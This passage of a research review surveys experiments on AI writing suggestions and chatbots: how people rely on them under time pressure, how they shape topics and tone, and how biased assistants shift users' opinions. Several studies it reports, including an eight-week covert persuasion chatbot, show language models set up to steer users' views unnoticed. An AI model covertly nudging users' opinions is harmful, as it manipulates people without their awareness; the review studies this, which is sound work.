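If an expert's first estimate was 20%, the AI's estimate was 40% and the expert's final answer was 30%, reliance would be 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The experts generally moved a little further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown, which need not have pushed more of them over the threshold. The equivalent in email would be keeping slightly more of the suggested draft rather than accepting more drafts outright.

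### Whichever answer came first

Two older studies seem to disagree about whether people accept more or fewer AI suggestions when they have more time. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people predicted students' performance while seeing an AI's prediction from the start, and they were better able to depart from a wrong prediction when they had more time. But in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang found that people followed AI suggestions more when they had longer to make their final decision.

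The experiments differed in when people saw the suggestion. Cao and colleagues showed it only after people had given their own answer, and people generally kept that answer. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, point out that both results are consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one has. The first answer came from the AI in one experiment and from the person in the other, and in both cases people needed time to move away from it.

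In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared people who saw an AI's recommendation alongside the question with people who saw it only after they had answered. Participants used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Overreliance meant giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

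In the first experiment, with 159 people, the timer was switched on or off every five minutes. Overreliance on recommendations shown at the start rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which could be chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with the timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, so the periods without a timer included hurried people too. In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without. Time pressure significantly increased overreliance on recommendations shown at the start (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, people who saw recommendations at the start were also faster than those who saw them later or got a mixture of the two, and about as accurate.

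Hua's participants gave their own answers first and still changed them more often under pressure. In this apparent exception, hurry affected a different part of the decision. Participants saw the faces only briefly but could take as long as they liked to reconsider. A rushed look leaves a person with a weak first answer that is easy to give up, whereas a rushed revision leaves no time to give up even a weak answer. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Cao and colleagues found that shortening the initial look had different effects in different tasks.

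Advice that arrives late can still help people in a hurry. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical professionals a limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants made more correct decisions when an AI provided a summary and a recommendation than when they had no AI support, although the recommendation was sometimes wrong. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, and some participants used it to check a decision they had already formed. Because every participant had limited time, the experiment cannot show what they would have done with the same advice and no deadline.

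### Ten minutes or thirty

All these tasks end in a choice or a number, but Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a writing task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. The evidence was in seven documents of varying trustworthiness. People had either 10 minutes, which pilot participants had found too short, or 30, which they had found ample. Participants could use a chatbot that had all the documents during the first third of the time, during the last third, throughout or not at all.

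The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, and also for referring to the documents and assessing their trustworthiness. They lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors.

| | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
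| Gain from the extra time | 0.71 | 1.22 | 3.91 | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes and the worst when given 30, which Zhi and colleagues call a reversal. There is clear statistical evidence that the value of extra time depended on when people had the chatbot. It remains uncertain whether early access made the 30-minute essays worse than no access would have, because no two groups' scores differed significantly at that length. At 10 minutes, both groups with early access scored significantly higher than the group that got the chatbot late, but not significantly higher than the group without one.

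Early access seems to have limited what people added themselves. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that did not appear in the chatbot's answers to that person. People who got the chatbot late included 1.80 more such arguments when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10. The increase was 0.28 for people who had it in the first third and 0.07 for people who had it throughout. Early users had as long to work alone as late users, but only after reading the chatbot's answers.

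This count is a little unfair to people who used the chatbot a lot, because an argument the chatbot listed doesn't count as the writer's own, even if she had already thought of it. With 30 minutes, people with constant access saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in the chatbot's answers, and late users saw 3.65. But other measures showed a similar pattern. With 30 minutes, people with constant access looked at fewer documents while writing than people without a chatbot (2.4 compared with 3.6) and afterwards remembered the main points of fewer documents.

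Late access had a different benefit, which was to make essays less one-sided. People who worked for 30 minutes without the chatbot tended to argue for one side, while those who got it for the last 10 minutes wrote significantly less one-sided essays with about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, then added an average of about two points in its favour that the chatbot had also mentioned. One asked the chatbot whether the city should take the money, then added that accepting would bring immediate financial relief. The chatbot changed these essays, but the writers already had a position to judge its points against. Late access helped little when people had only 10 minutes in total, and 38% of that group said they had made little or no use of the chatbot.

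Early help can be an advantage when there is time to think. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), teams developing a new product made better decisions when a chatbot helped them in the first half of the task rather than the second. That chatbot supplied information critical to the decision. Zhi's participants could have found everything in the documents, so an early summary gave them a reason to stop reading.

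The essays also provide a direct test of whether hurried writers use more of a system's wording. Zhi and colleagues matched each sentence in an essay to the chatbot sentence that shared the most words with it, then calculated what share of the whole essay overlapped. Among people with constant access whose essays showed any overlap, hurry hardly changed this share, which was 50.7% with 10 minutes and 49.2% with 30.

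Those averages include only people with some overlap, who made up 64% of the group given 10 minutes and 85% of the group given 30. If everyone else counts as zero, the average was about 32% for the hurried group and 42% for the other. So hurried writers used less of the chatbot's wording overall, perhaps because some never found time to consult it. The measure is crude, since a writer and a chatbot working from the same documents will share some words anyway.

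People's descriptions of their approach give a slightly different picture. Among those with constant access to the chatbot, 26% of hurried people said they put its text directly into their essays. Fewer than 14% of those with 30 minutes said this, and checking facts was much more common among them. People who had the chatbot only at the start showed no such drop in direct copying.

### How much of this applies to an email?

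Swaroop's second experiment is closest to a suggested reply in its order of events, because the recommendation appeared with the question, just as the buttons appear below the message. The experiment supports the worry that a hurried writer will accept a poor suggestion she would otherwise have rejected. But its puzzles took most people over half a minute, so copying the AI saved them more work than a suggested reply saves someone who already knows whether she is free tomorrow and only has to type the answer for a few seconds.

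She is also the best authority on what she wants to say, an advantage that Hua's participants lacked. Their results suggest that hurry should matter least when she is sure of her reply and most when she has no settled view. She may also see the buttons only after making up her mind, for example if she first reads the email as a notification on her phone. Being rushed should then help her keep to her own answer.

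Zhi's essays resemble the longer drafts that Gemini and Copilot now write, in which the user may have several points to make and reasons to give. They have little in common with short replies like "Sure, I'll be there", which the user only has to tap. But a full draft that appears unasked is more finished than most of what Zhi's participants got from their chatbot. They had to ask it questions, seldom copied its answers, and could not submit an essay with a single click.

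Most of these experiments also showed a countdown on the screen, whereas people answering email often have to guess how long they have. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* found that people who receive non-urgent work emails overestimate how quickly the sender expects an answer, and that a short note from the sender about when a reply is needed reduces this error. Some of the time pressure the project manager feels may therefore be imagined, but it could still affect her decision.

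The project manager's time limit also usually applies to a whole inbox rather than to each message. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes an experiment in which people had a fixed time for a set of tasks and sensibly spent more of it on the harder ones. Wenker's participants couldn't do this, because he limited the time for each email separately. With half an hour for forty messages, the project manager could tap "Thanks!" under most of them and spend ten minutes on the one that needs thought. Accepting more suggestions would then give her more time to decide what to say in the messages that matter.

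## Do suggestions change what people write for themselves?

Suggestions influence which topics people write about, even in the words they type themselves. There is much less evidence that suggestions change the tone of those words, as Wenker's theory predicts. Suggestions probably influence topics less by priming people than by reminding them of things and giving them sentences to judge when they would otherwise be composing their own.

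### Typed words as a test of priming

As with Wenker's results, self-written text is a better test of priming than whole texts, which contain the system's words whether or not anyone was primed. But accepting a suggestion can also change self-written text without priming. Suppose the project manager accepts the inline suggestion "The new office layout will reduce noise because". Whatever she types next has to be about noise, even if she wasn't primed. Or suppose she accepts a complete sentence about noise that she would otherwise have typed herself. Her self-written text then mentions noise less, although the suggestion hasn't changed what she says.

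### Early experiments on whole texts

Arnold and colleagues had 38 people write four restaurant reviews each. The phone keyboard offered phrases that leaned positive for two of the reviews and more negative ones for the other two. Raters then scored the complete reviews. On their scale from 0 to 2, positive content averaged 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones. That difference was about three quarters as large as the difference made by one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. Because the raters scored complete reviews, the results reflect both the phrases people accepted and the text they wrote themselves.

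*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) then added a comparison with no suggestions. In the study, 109 people wrote captions for 12 photographs. Depending on the condition, the keyboard always offered three words at a time, never offered any, or offered them only when the software was confident. The researchers called a word predictable if the software would have offered it before the writer entered its first letter. They also applied this test to captions written without suggestions.

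Captions written with suggestions always visible contained an average of 5.6 unpredictable words, compared with 6.7 without suggestions. They were also slightly shorter (13.9 words versus 14.6), although tapping takes less effort than typing. Arnold and colleagues think that suggestions may lead people to skip words. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" on a button, tap it and leave out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% contained at least one place where this could have happened, though that figure measures only how often the opportunity arises. Such an effect would be easy to miss, because a record of accepted suggestions would include "tennis", which the writer would have used anyway, but would not show that "green" had been left out.

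In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 118 people in India and the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them received inline suggestions from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale that ends at 1. A simple program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the 55% expected from always guessing India.

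Much of this convergence would have happened even if nobody's own writing had changed. Accepted suggestions made up 53% of the Indian writers' text and 42% of the Americans', and two people who take about half their text from the same model will sound more alike. Agarwal and colleagues did not analyse the self-written text separately.

The researchers looked at what people chose to write about. The first food that the system suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indian writers who had suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, while none of those without suggestions did. That difference could easily be chance, and although the system tended to suggest Christmas first, this made almost no difference to how many Indians wrote about Christmas. Still, the sushi essays illustrate how accepting one suggestion can determine the sentences that follow, since the writer then has to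 say why she likes sushi.

The same experiment suggests a limit on priming. When writers rejected a suggestion, 69% of the time they did so within half a second by continuing to type. They can hardly have read many of the suggestions they dismissed this quickly in full.

### Does a cheerful menu make typed messages more cheerful?

In 2021, Hannah Mieczkowski and colleagues published a laboratory experiment in which 35 pairs of people worked on a communication task over Google Hangouts, with or without its suggested replies. Naaman reported in *My AI must have been broken*, a talk on this and related research, that the suggested replies made the language more positive. But according to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), this effect did not carry over to messages people wrote themselves.

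*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger experiments. In the first, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue in a messaging app. The researchers randomly assigned each person, independently of their partner, to see Google's suggested replies or not. Messages from people who saw suggestions were slightly more positive, with an average sentiment 0.026 higher (p = 0.04). When the researchers excluded messages sent by tapping a suggestion, the difference was 0.019 and no longer significant (p = 0.18).

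This result doesn't establish whether merely seeing the suggestions affected what people typed, although Hohenstein and colleagues concluded that it had not. Leaving out the tapped messages reduced the estimate by only about a quarter, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduced estimate runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.05. The typed messages might therefore have been unaffected, or they might have changed as much as the messages overall.

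The second experiment gives better support for their conclusion. It split 291 pairs into four groups, which saw positive suggested replies, negative ones, Google's or none. Conversations were about 0.35 standard deviations more negative with the negative suggestions than with the positive ones. When the researchers removed the tapped messages and compared only the typed ones, the four groups hardly differed (p = 0.78), though with about 73 pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

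Only one result on tone holds when the AI's text is excluded, and it concerns the other person's suggestions, although *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes the effects on tone as persisting. In the first experiment, people whose partners used more suggested replies typed more positive messages themselves. The estimated increase was about 0.02 for every additional tenth of the partner's messages that were suggested replies. People did not know whether their partner had access to suggested replies.

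Hancock had already speculated, in Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email*, that Gmail's cheerful replies might prime recipients to answer in the same tone. The result is consistent with that idea, but also with ordinary politeness, since most people answer a friendly message in a friendly way. In either case, the cheerful wording had an effect after somebody sent it, so the suggestions a colleague sends may affect the project manager's tone more than those she sees on her own screen.

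### How a suggestion gets into a writer's own words

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between reading a suggestion and typing the next sentence. They asked 19 people to write a post about the effect of social media on society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, a language model offered an inline suggestion. The researchers had set the model to take either a positive or a critical view of social media, and told the writers only afterwards. Right after finishing, the writers watched a replay of their session and told an interviewer what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

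Bhat and colleagues concluded that many of these people were writing in an unusual way, which they call reactive writing. It begins with attention capture, in which the writer stops to think, a sentence appears at the cursor, and she reads it. One participant, a trained writer, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and tried typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

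The writer then decides whether to include the sentence, mainly based on whether she agrees with it. The standard for agreement was often low. One participant accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The resulting post covered fake news, mental health and harassment, which the participant had not intended to discuss.

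After accepting a suggestion, writers often personalised it. One removed "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The same person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain it and added their own experience to support the suggested point.

Even a rejected suggestion could influence what people wrote next. Two participants who disliked the positive assistant's suggestions began to argue against them. One said that a suggestion "made me want to push back at it", and wrote negatively about the same topic. We would miss this effect if we looked only at accepted text.

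One participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then trusted the system enough to accept them with Tab without reading to the end. This happened within a single short session, so early success with the suggestions seems a better explanation than habit.

### What 1,291 sessions add

To see whether these patterns were common, Bhat and colleagues analysed the logs of an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which people wrote about the same question. They used 1,291 sessions: 462 without suggestions, 423 with a positive assistant and 406 with a critical one.

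People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in 248 to 250 seconds compared with 269 for people without one. They spent around 110 seconds not typing while suggestions were on their screens. The researchers calculated that the group without an assistant would have had suggestions on screen for 72 seconds if it had received any. They attribute the extra 40 seconds or so to evaluating suggestions. This is plausible, though some people may have been waiting for the next suggestion or thinking about something else.

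The time people spend reading suggestions doesn't always offset most of the time they save. Agarwal's participants finished 30% to 35% sooner with suggestions. Their suggestions appeared after a much shorter pause, they accepted more of their text from the system, and they had to write only 50 words.

Bhat and colleagues then used language models to sort the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections. They compared how often each topic appeared in the suggestions with how much people wrote about it.

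| | All text | Self-written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion on it, compared with none | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion on it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Variation in topics that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |

If someone had a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness without a suggestion about it, these odds would raise the chance to about 50% in the whole text and 29% in the words they typed themselves. People wrote 44% of the 4.43 extra words per suggestion themselves. If suggestions caused all of the extra words, a record of accepted text would miss almost half of them.

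### Who influenced whom?

The suggestions may not have caused all of the similarity between them and what people write, because the system processes the writer's text before it suggests anything. If she has started a paragraph on loneliness, the system is likely to suggest more about loneliness, so the shared topic comes from her. Someone with a lot to say about loneliness will also pause more often while writing about it, and so receive more suggestions on that topic.

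A small bias of this kind could produce the whole result for self-written text. Suppose that suggestions influence no one and that 40 out of 100 people write about addiction. The system responds to what people have typed, so it suggests addiction to 25 of those 40 but to only 30 of the other 60. Among people who saw the suggestion, 25 wrote about addiction and 30 did not. Among the rest, 15 did and 30 did not. The odds of writing about addiction are 1.67 times as high for those who saw the suggestion, slightly more than the 1.65 that Bhat and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

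The comparison between the two assistants is sounder, because the experimenters assigned them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant. People with the positive one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. The writers' own interests should have been about the same in every group, so the suggestions did change what people wrote about.

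It is harder to say how far this holds for self-written text. Among people with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text, about half of which people had typed themselves. But the main comparison between the groups includes accepted sentences. For self-written text, the researchers report a correlation across topics and assistants. Some of that correlation may arise because certain topics, such as keeping in touch with friends, are common in both people's writing and language models' output. A better analysis would compare, for each topic, how much people typed about it with each assistant.

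Researchers could also keep suggestions from adapting to the writer by showing everyone the same ones before they start writing. Older suggested-reply systems came close to this because they chose their options from the incoming message alone. When a reply resembles one of Gmail's newer suggestions, it may be because the system has learned to imitate the writer.

### How closely do answers resemble a suggestion?

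*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) dealt with this problem by using fixed suggestions. Its 47 participants read "After Twenty Years", O. Henry's short story about a man named Bob who returns to meet an old friend without knowing that the friend is now a policeman. They judged whether Bob's decision was wise and rewrote the last scene from the friend's point of view. Each participant had an AI suggestion for one of these tasks, either a full answer for the judgment or a short outline for the rewrite.

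Two answers about the same story will share many words anyway, so the researchers also compared each suggestion with the answers of people who had not seen it.

| Resemblance to the suggestion | Full answer, not seen | Full answer, seen | Outline, not seen | Outline, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| "Structure" | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
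| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

People who saw the full answer wrote texts that were significantly closer to it in shared words, structure and sentiment. For the outline, only the increase in similarity of sentiment was significant. Welzel and Vincent tested many related measures and describe the results as exploratory, but the increases in shared words and similarity of sentiment for the full answer are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

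The score for shared words is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. If the answer and the suggestion each contained 100 different words, the number in common would rise from about 19 to 23. This is a small increase, and it needn't reflect a change in anyone's style. The task required two details from the story, and the suggestion quoted several, including Bob's remark that he had come a thousand miles. Someone who took a useful detail from the suggestion would share a few more words with it.

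The measure of structure is largely a second measure of vocabulary, so it doesn't establish whether people reused sentence forms. It labels each word by part of speech, then compares the labelled words, which means two texts can score highly even if their sentences are built quite differently. A test for structural priming would have to compare sentence constructions.

Because the full answer and the outline came with different tasks, we can't tell whether the form of the help or the task made the difference. Most of these measures may also miss some of the outline's influence, since an outline contains few words to copy and someone could follow it point by point and still score low. Of the participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had the outline and 15 had the full answer, and more of them mentioned getting a direction from it than taking its wording.

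Welzel and Vincent also built a writing program that shows people how much they are borrowing from AI. The user pastes in any AI text she has consulted, and bars beside her draft rise and fall with its similarity to that text. Four students tried it. One tried to lower the bars, and another saw they were low and decided there was room to rely on the AI more. The bars could alert someone to a phrase she had copied without thinking, but they would help less with a borrowed idea, because she could lower them by rewording the sentence and keeping the point.

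### Priming, reminding or judging?

If suggestions primed writers as Wenker proposes, the words people typed themselves should lean towards the suggestions' tone. In Hohenstein's second experiment, they showed no detectable shift in that direction. The writers who argued with the positive assistant took up its topic but reversed its tone. None of these experiments tested for structural priming in self-written text, so the prediction with the most laboratory support remains open.

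Reminding explains the arguments better. A suggestion brings up a subject, and the writer responds with her own views. Bhat and colleagues compare this to priming research in which brief exposure to an idea makes it come to mind more easily. A reminder is priming in that loose sense, but the writer may be fully aware of it. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, though they may have noticed this only during the replay.

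The change from composing to judging, unlike reminding alone, explains how someone who planned to praise social media could end up with a mostly critical post and agree with every sentence. They already knew about harassment and fake news, but if they had simply written what they thought, they would probably have started with the benefits. Instead, they judged whether each suggestion was wrong, and accepted it because they thought it wasn't. They gave up much of the choice of which points to make, even though they could still reject each one.

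The same thing could happen with a suggested reply. A project manager who would have offered to come for the first half hour might read "Sure, I'll be there", see nothing wrong with it and tap it, even without priming or a deadline. But the evidence for this change of task comes mainly from 19 interviews about an assistant designed to promote one side of an issue. Most people can agree with some statements from both sides of that issue, but they can rarely agree with both a yes and a no about whether they are free tomorrow.

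An experiment could separate the explanations by having half the writers note down their main points before any suggestion appears. If suggestions work mainly by getting people to judge a reply instead of composing one, the writers with notes should be more likely to stick to their own topics. If suggestions prime wording, those writers should still pick up phrases and sentence forms. The chatbot essay experiment gives some reason to expect the notes to help, since people who had time to work alone before consulting the chatbot contributed more arguments of their own.

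## Do the effects outlast the message?

People who write with a biased assistant report opinions closer to its side a few minutes later. The main experiments did not measure their opinions again after a week or a month, so it is unclear whether suggestions change people's minds or only the next few answers they give.

If priming causes the shift, the shift should fade quickly, as priming effects do in word-recognition experiments. Suppose the project manager reads an inline suggestion that praises the new office layout. If the suggestion only primes her, she should like the layout most just after reading the suggestion, less once she has thought about something else, and by the next morning no more than she did originally. If she still likes it better a month later, something other than priming must be keeping her opinion higher. She may have learned a new fact, for instance, or come to regard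 the opinion as her own.

### The first demonstration

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment whose logs Bhat's team later sorted by topic. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had inline suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant.

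Of the people who had written alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. The positive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The posts shifted more, by about 0.5 standard deviations. Opinions and posts were measured differently, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to have written posts that were more one-sided than the opinions they later reported.

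Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study what they had thought before writing. They did not ask beforehand because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. The recalled opinions had also shifted towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' real earlier opinions should have been about the same. Some people had apparently misremembered their old view or adjusted it to fit the new one.

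### Two follow-up experiments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
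| Essay topic | Standardized tests in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Source of suggestions | GPT-3.5, set to favour the tests | GPT-4, set to lean liberal or conservative depending on the topic |
| Comparison without suggestions | Yes | Yes |
| Additional groups | People who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing | People whom the researchers warned about the bias, before or after writing |
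| When people gave their opinions | After writing | Weeks before writing, and again after it |

In both experiments, opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Dolan puts the shift in the first at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided. That could mean that nearly half the participants moved one step, for example from neutral to mild agreement. In the second experiment, only people with the assistant moved away from their earlier answers.

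The gap of several weeks in the second experiment came before the writing, so it can't show how long the shift lasted. The final survey mixed the important question with unrelated ones, which makes it less likely that participants were just repeating the last sentence. But a few unrelated questions are a much weaker test of whether the shift lasts than a night's sleep before the survey would be.

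Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the majority were unaware of the influence. But some of the denials may have been correct. In the 2023 experiment, the share of people who approved of social media rose by ten percentage points, which could happen if only one person in ten changed their answer. About 34% of those whose views the assistant supported, and 20% of those whose views it opposed, said that it had inspired or changed their argument. That is enough people to account for the rise, but they may not be the same people whose answers changed.

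### The same arguments as a list

In the first experiment, the inline suggestions moved opinions more than the list of arguments did. This is the best evidence that content alone does not explain the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that part of the influence comes from people building the biased points into their own writing.

The list differed from the suggestions in other ways too. People read it once, before they started, and could skim it. The suggestions appeared one at a time at the cursor, where writers find them hard to ignore, according to Bhat and colleagues. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions than to the list. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded more cautiously that the extra information did not fully explain the influence. To test whether writing the points down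 matters, researchers could add a group that sees the same suggestions at the cursor but has no key to accept them.

### Warnings that did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others straight afterwards. Neither group shifted detectably less than people who got no warning. "Nothing helped," Naaman, who worked on the study, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

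Warnings seem to work better against chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who read it pushed back more. Two other studies found that notices shown before a conversation helped. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade. One version of the card also gave the chatbot's instructions word for word.

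The contrast with writing assistants is less sharp than it looks, because the second experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If its 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups (no assistant, an assistant without a warning, an assistant with a warning before, and an assistant with a warning after), each group had about 274 people. If the assistant moved opinions by 0.3 standard deviations, a warning that removed 28% of this effect would make a difference of about 0.08, roughly the same as the standard error of a simple comparison between two such groups. Taking people's earlier opinions into account would make the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to detect that difference. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the warnings "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, which is a safer conclusion than that they did nothing.

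### What could have moved people's opinions?

Four explanations are worth comparing, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Should a list of the same arguments work as well? | Should a warning help? | Should the shift last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Yes, if people read it just as recently | Yes, if they correct for the bias | No |
| New arguments | Yes, if people read it as closely | Partly, since a good reason is good whoever supplies it | Yes, if people remember the arguments |
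| Self-persuasion | No | Not much, once the words are the writer's own | Yes |
| Wish to appear consistent | No | Yes, if it comes afterwards and provides an excuse | Only while people remember what they wrote |

Defenders of priming hold that people who spot an attempt to influence them often resist it, yet the warned writers showed no clear sign of resisting. Priming more easily explains the weaker effect of the list. People read the list before writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so the ideas in the list had longer to fade before the survey. Priming therefore remains a possible cause of a shift that researchers measured within minutes.

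New arguments probably explain some of the shift. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more". Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments explain all of it, partly because posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, and they would expect arguments to convince people gradually. But the posts contained accepted suggestions, so they would have favoured that side from the start even if the writers' opinions changed only later. The comparison with the list is better evidence that arguments don't explain the whole shift, despite the difference in attention.

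### Persuading oneself in writing

Self-persuasion is people's tendency to be more convinced by arguments they have produced or developed themselves than by other people's. Psychologists have two main theories of why writing something can make a person believe it.

The older one is cognitive dissonance. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises Leon Festinger's original version, in which people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and the discomfort motivates them to remove the conflict. Someone who has written an essay against her own view can't easily undo that, so she may change her view instead.

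*Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change* describes a typical test. Students strongly opposed a proposed four-year bachelor's degree, rating it 1.89 on average on a scale from 0 to 9. A week later, the experimenter asked them to write an essay in favour of it, but let them refuse. The choice matters because someone who has to write the essay has an excuse and feels less conflict.

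The role of discomfort is unclear. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, used this kind of task in studies of 44 and 106 people. Those who reported more negative feelings about writing the essay changed their attitudes less, and those who reported more positive feelings changed them more. If discomfort drives the change, one might expect the opposite. But people reported their feelings after writing, and those who had already changed their minds by then may have felt better as a result.

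Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by observing what they do, as an onlooker would. The theory doesn't require them to feel discomfort. A project manager who has never thought about the office layout might see that she has written two sentences in its favour and conclude that she likes it.

This fits writing with an assistant better than dissonance does, because writers mostly accept sentences they already half agree with and so have little conflict to resolve. It also fits because they accept suggestions freely and often add their own examples. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this combination of choice and elaboration could lead writers to persuade themselves, but their study did not test the idea.

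If self-persuasion is the main cause, people who accept more suggestions should shift more. Jakesch and colleagues found this pattern, but people who probably agreed with the assistant beforehand also accepted more of its text, so agreement may have come first. Under this explanation, writers who argue against a suggestion should, if anything, move further from its position, but nobody seems to have tested this.

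The people who accepted no suggestions could be a problem for this explanation. They made up about 30% of those shown suggestions in the first experiment, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. They might have made the suggested points in their own words. But Williams-Ceci's wording in the same article is slightly different. She said attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the average still moved with those people included.

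### Or do people just want to look consistent?

Someone who has just written that social media harms society may give a matching answer in the survey to avoid looking foolish, without having changed her mind. This would explain why the list had less effect, since people who read it presumably wrote less biased essays, and matching those essays would shift their survey answers less. It could also explain the shift in what people said they used to think.

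The experiments partly guard against the possibility that participants reported opinions only to match their posts. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main question straight after the writing task, and only about 14% of their participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. But a person can want to match her own post without knowing what the study is about. Warnings given after writing made no clear difference, which counts slightly against this explanation, because a warned participant could have blamed the assistant for the post and gone back to her real opinion. It also counts against dissonance, since blaming the assistant would have removed the conflict between post and opinion, unless people had already changed their minds by the time they heard about the bias.

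Self-persuasion is the best single explanation of both results, but only by a small margin. The list may have received less attention, and the test of warnings may have been too weak. A delayed survey would better distinguish these explanations than another immediate one, especially if it came from researchers with no apparent link to the writing task.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Hidden influence can also be very weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The researchers modified one group's chatbot to argue covertly against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

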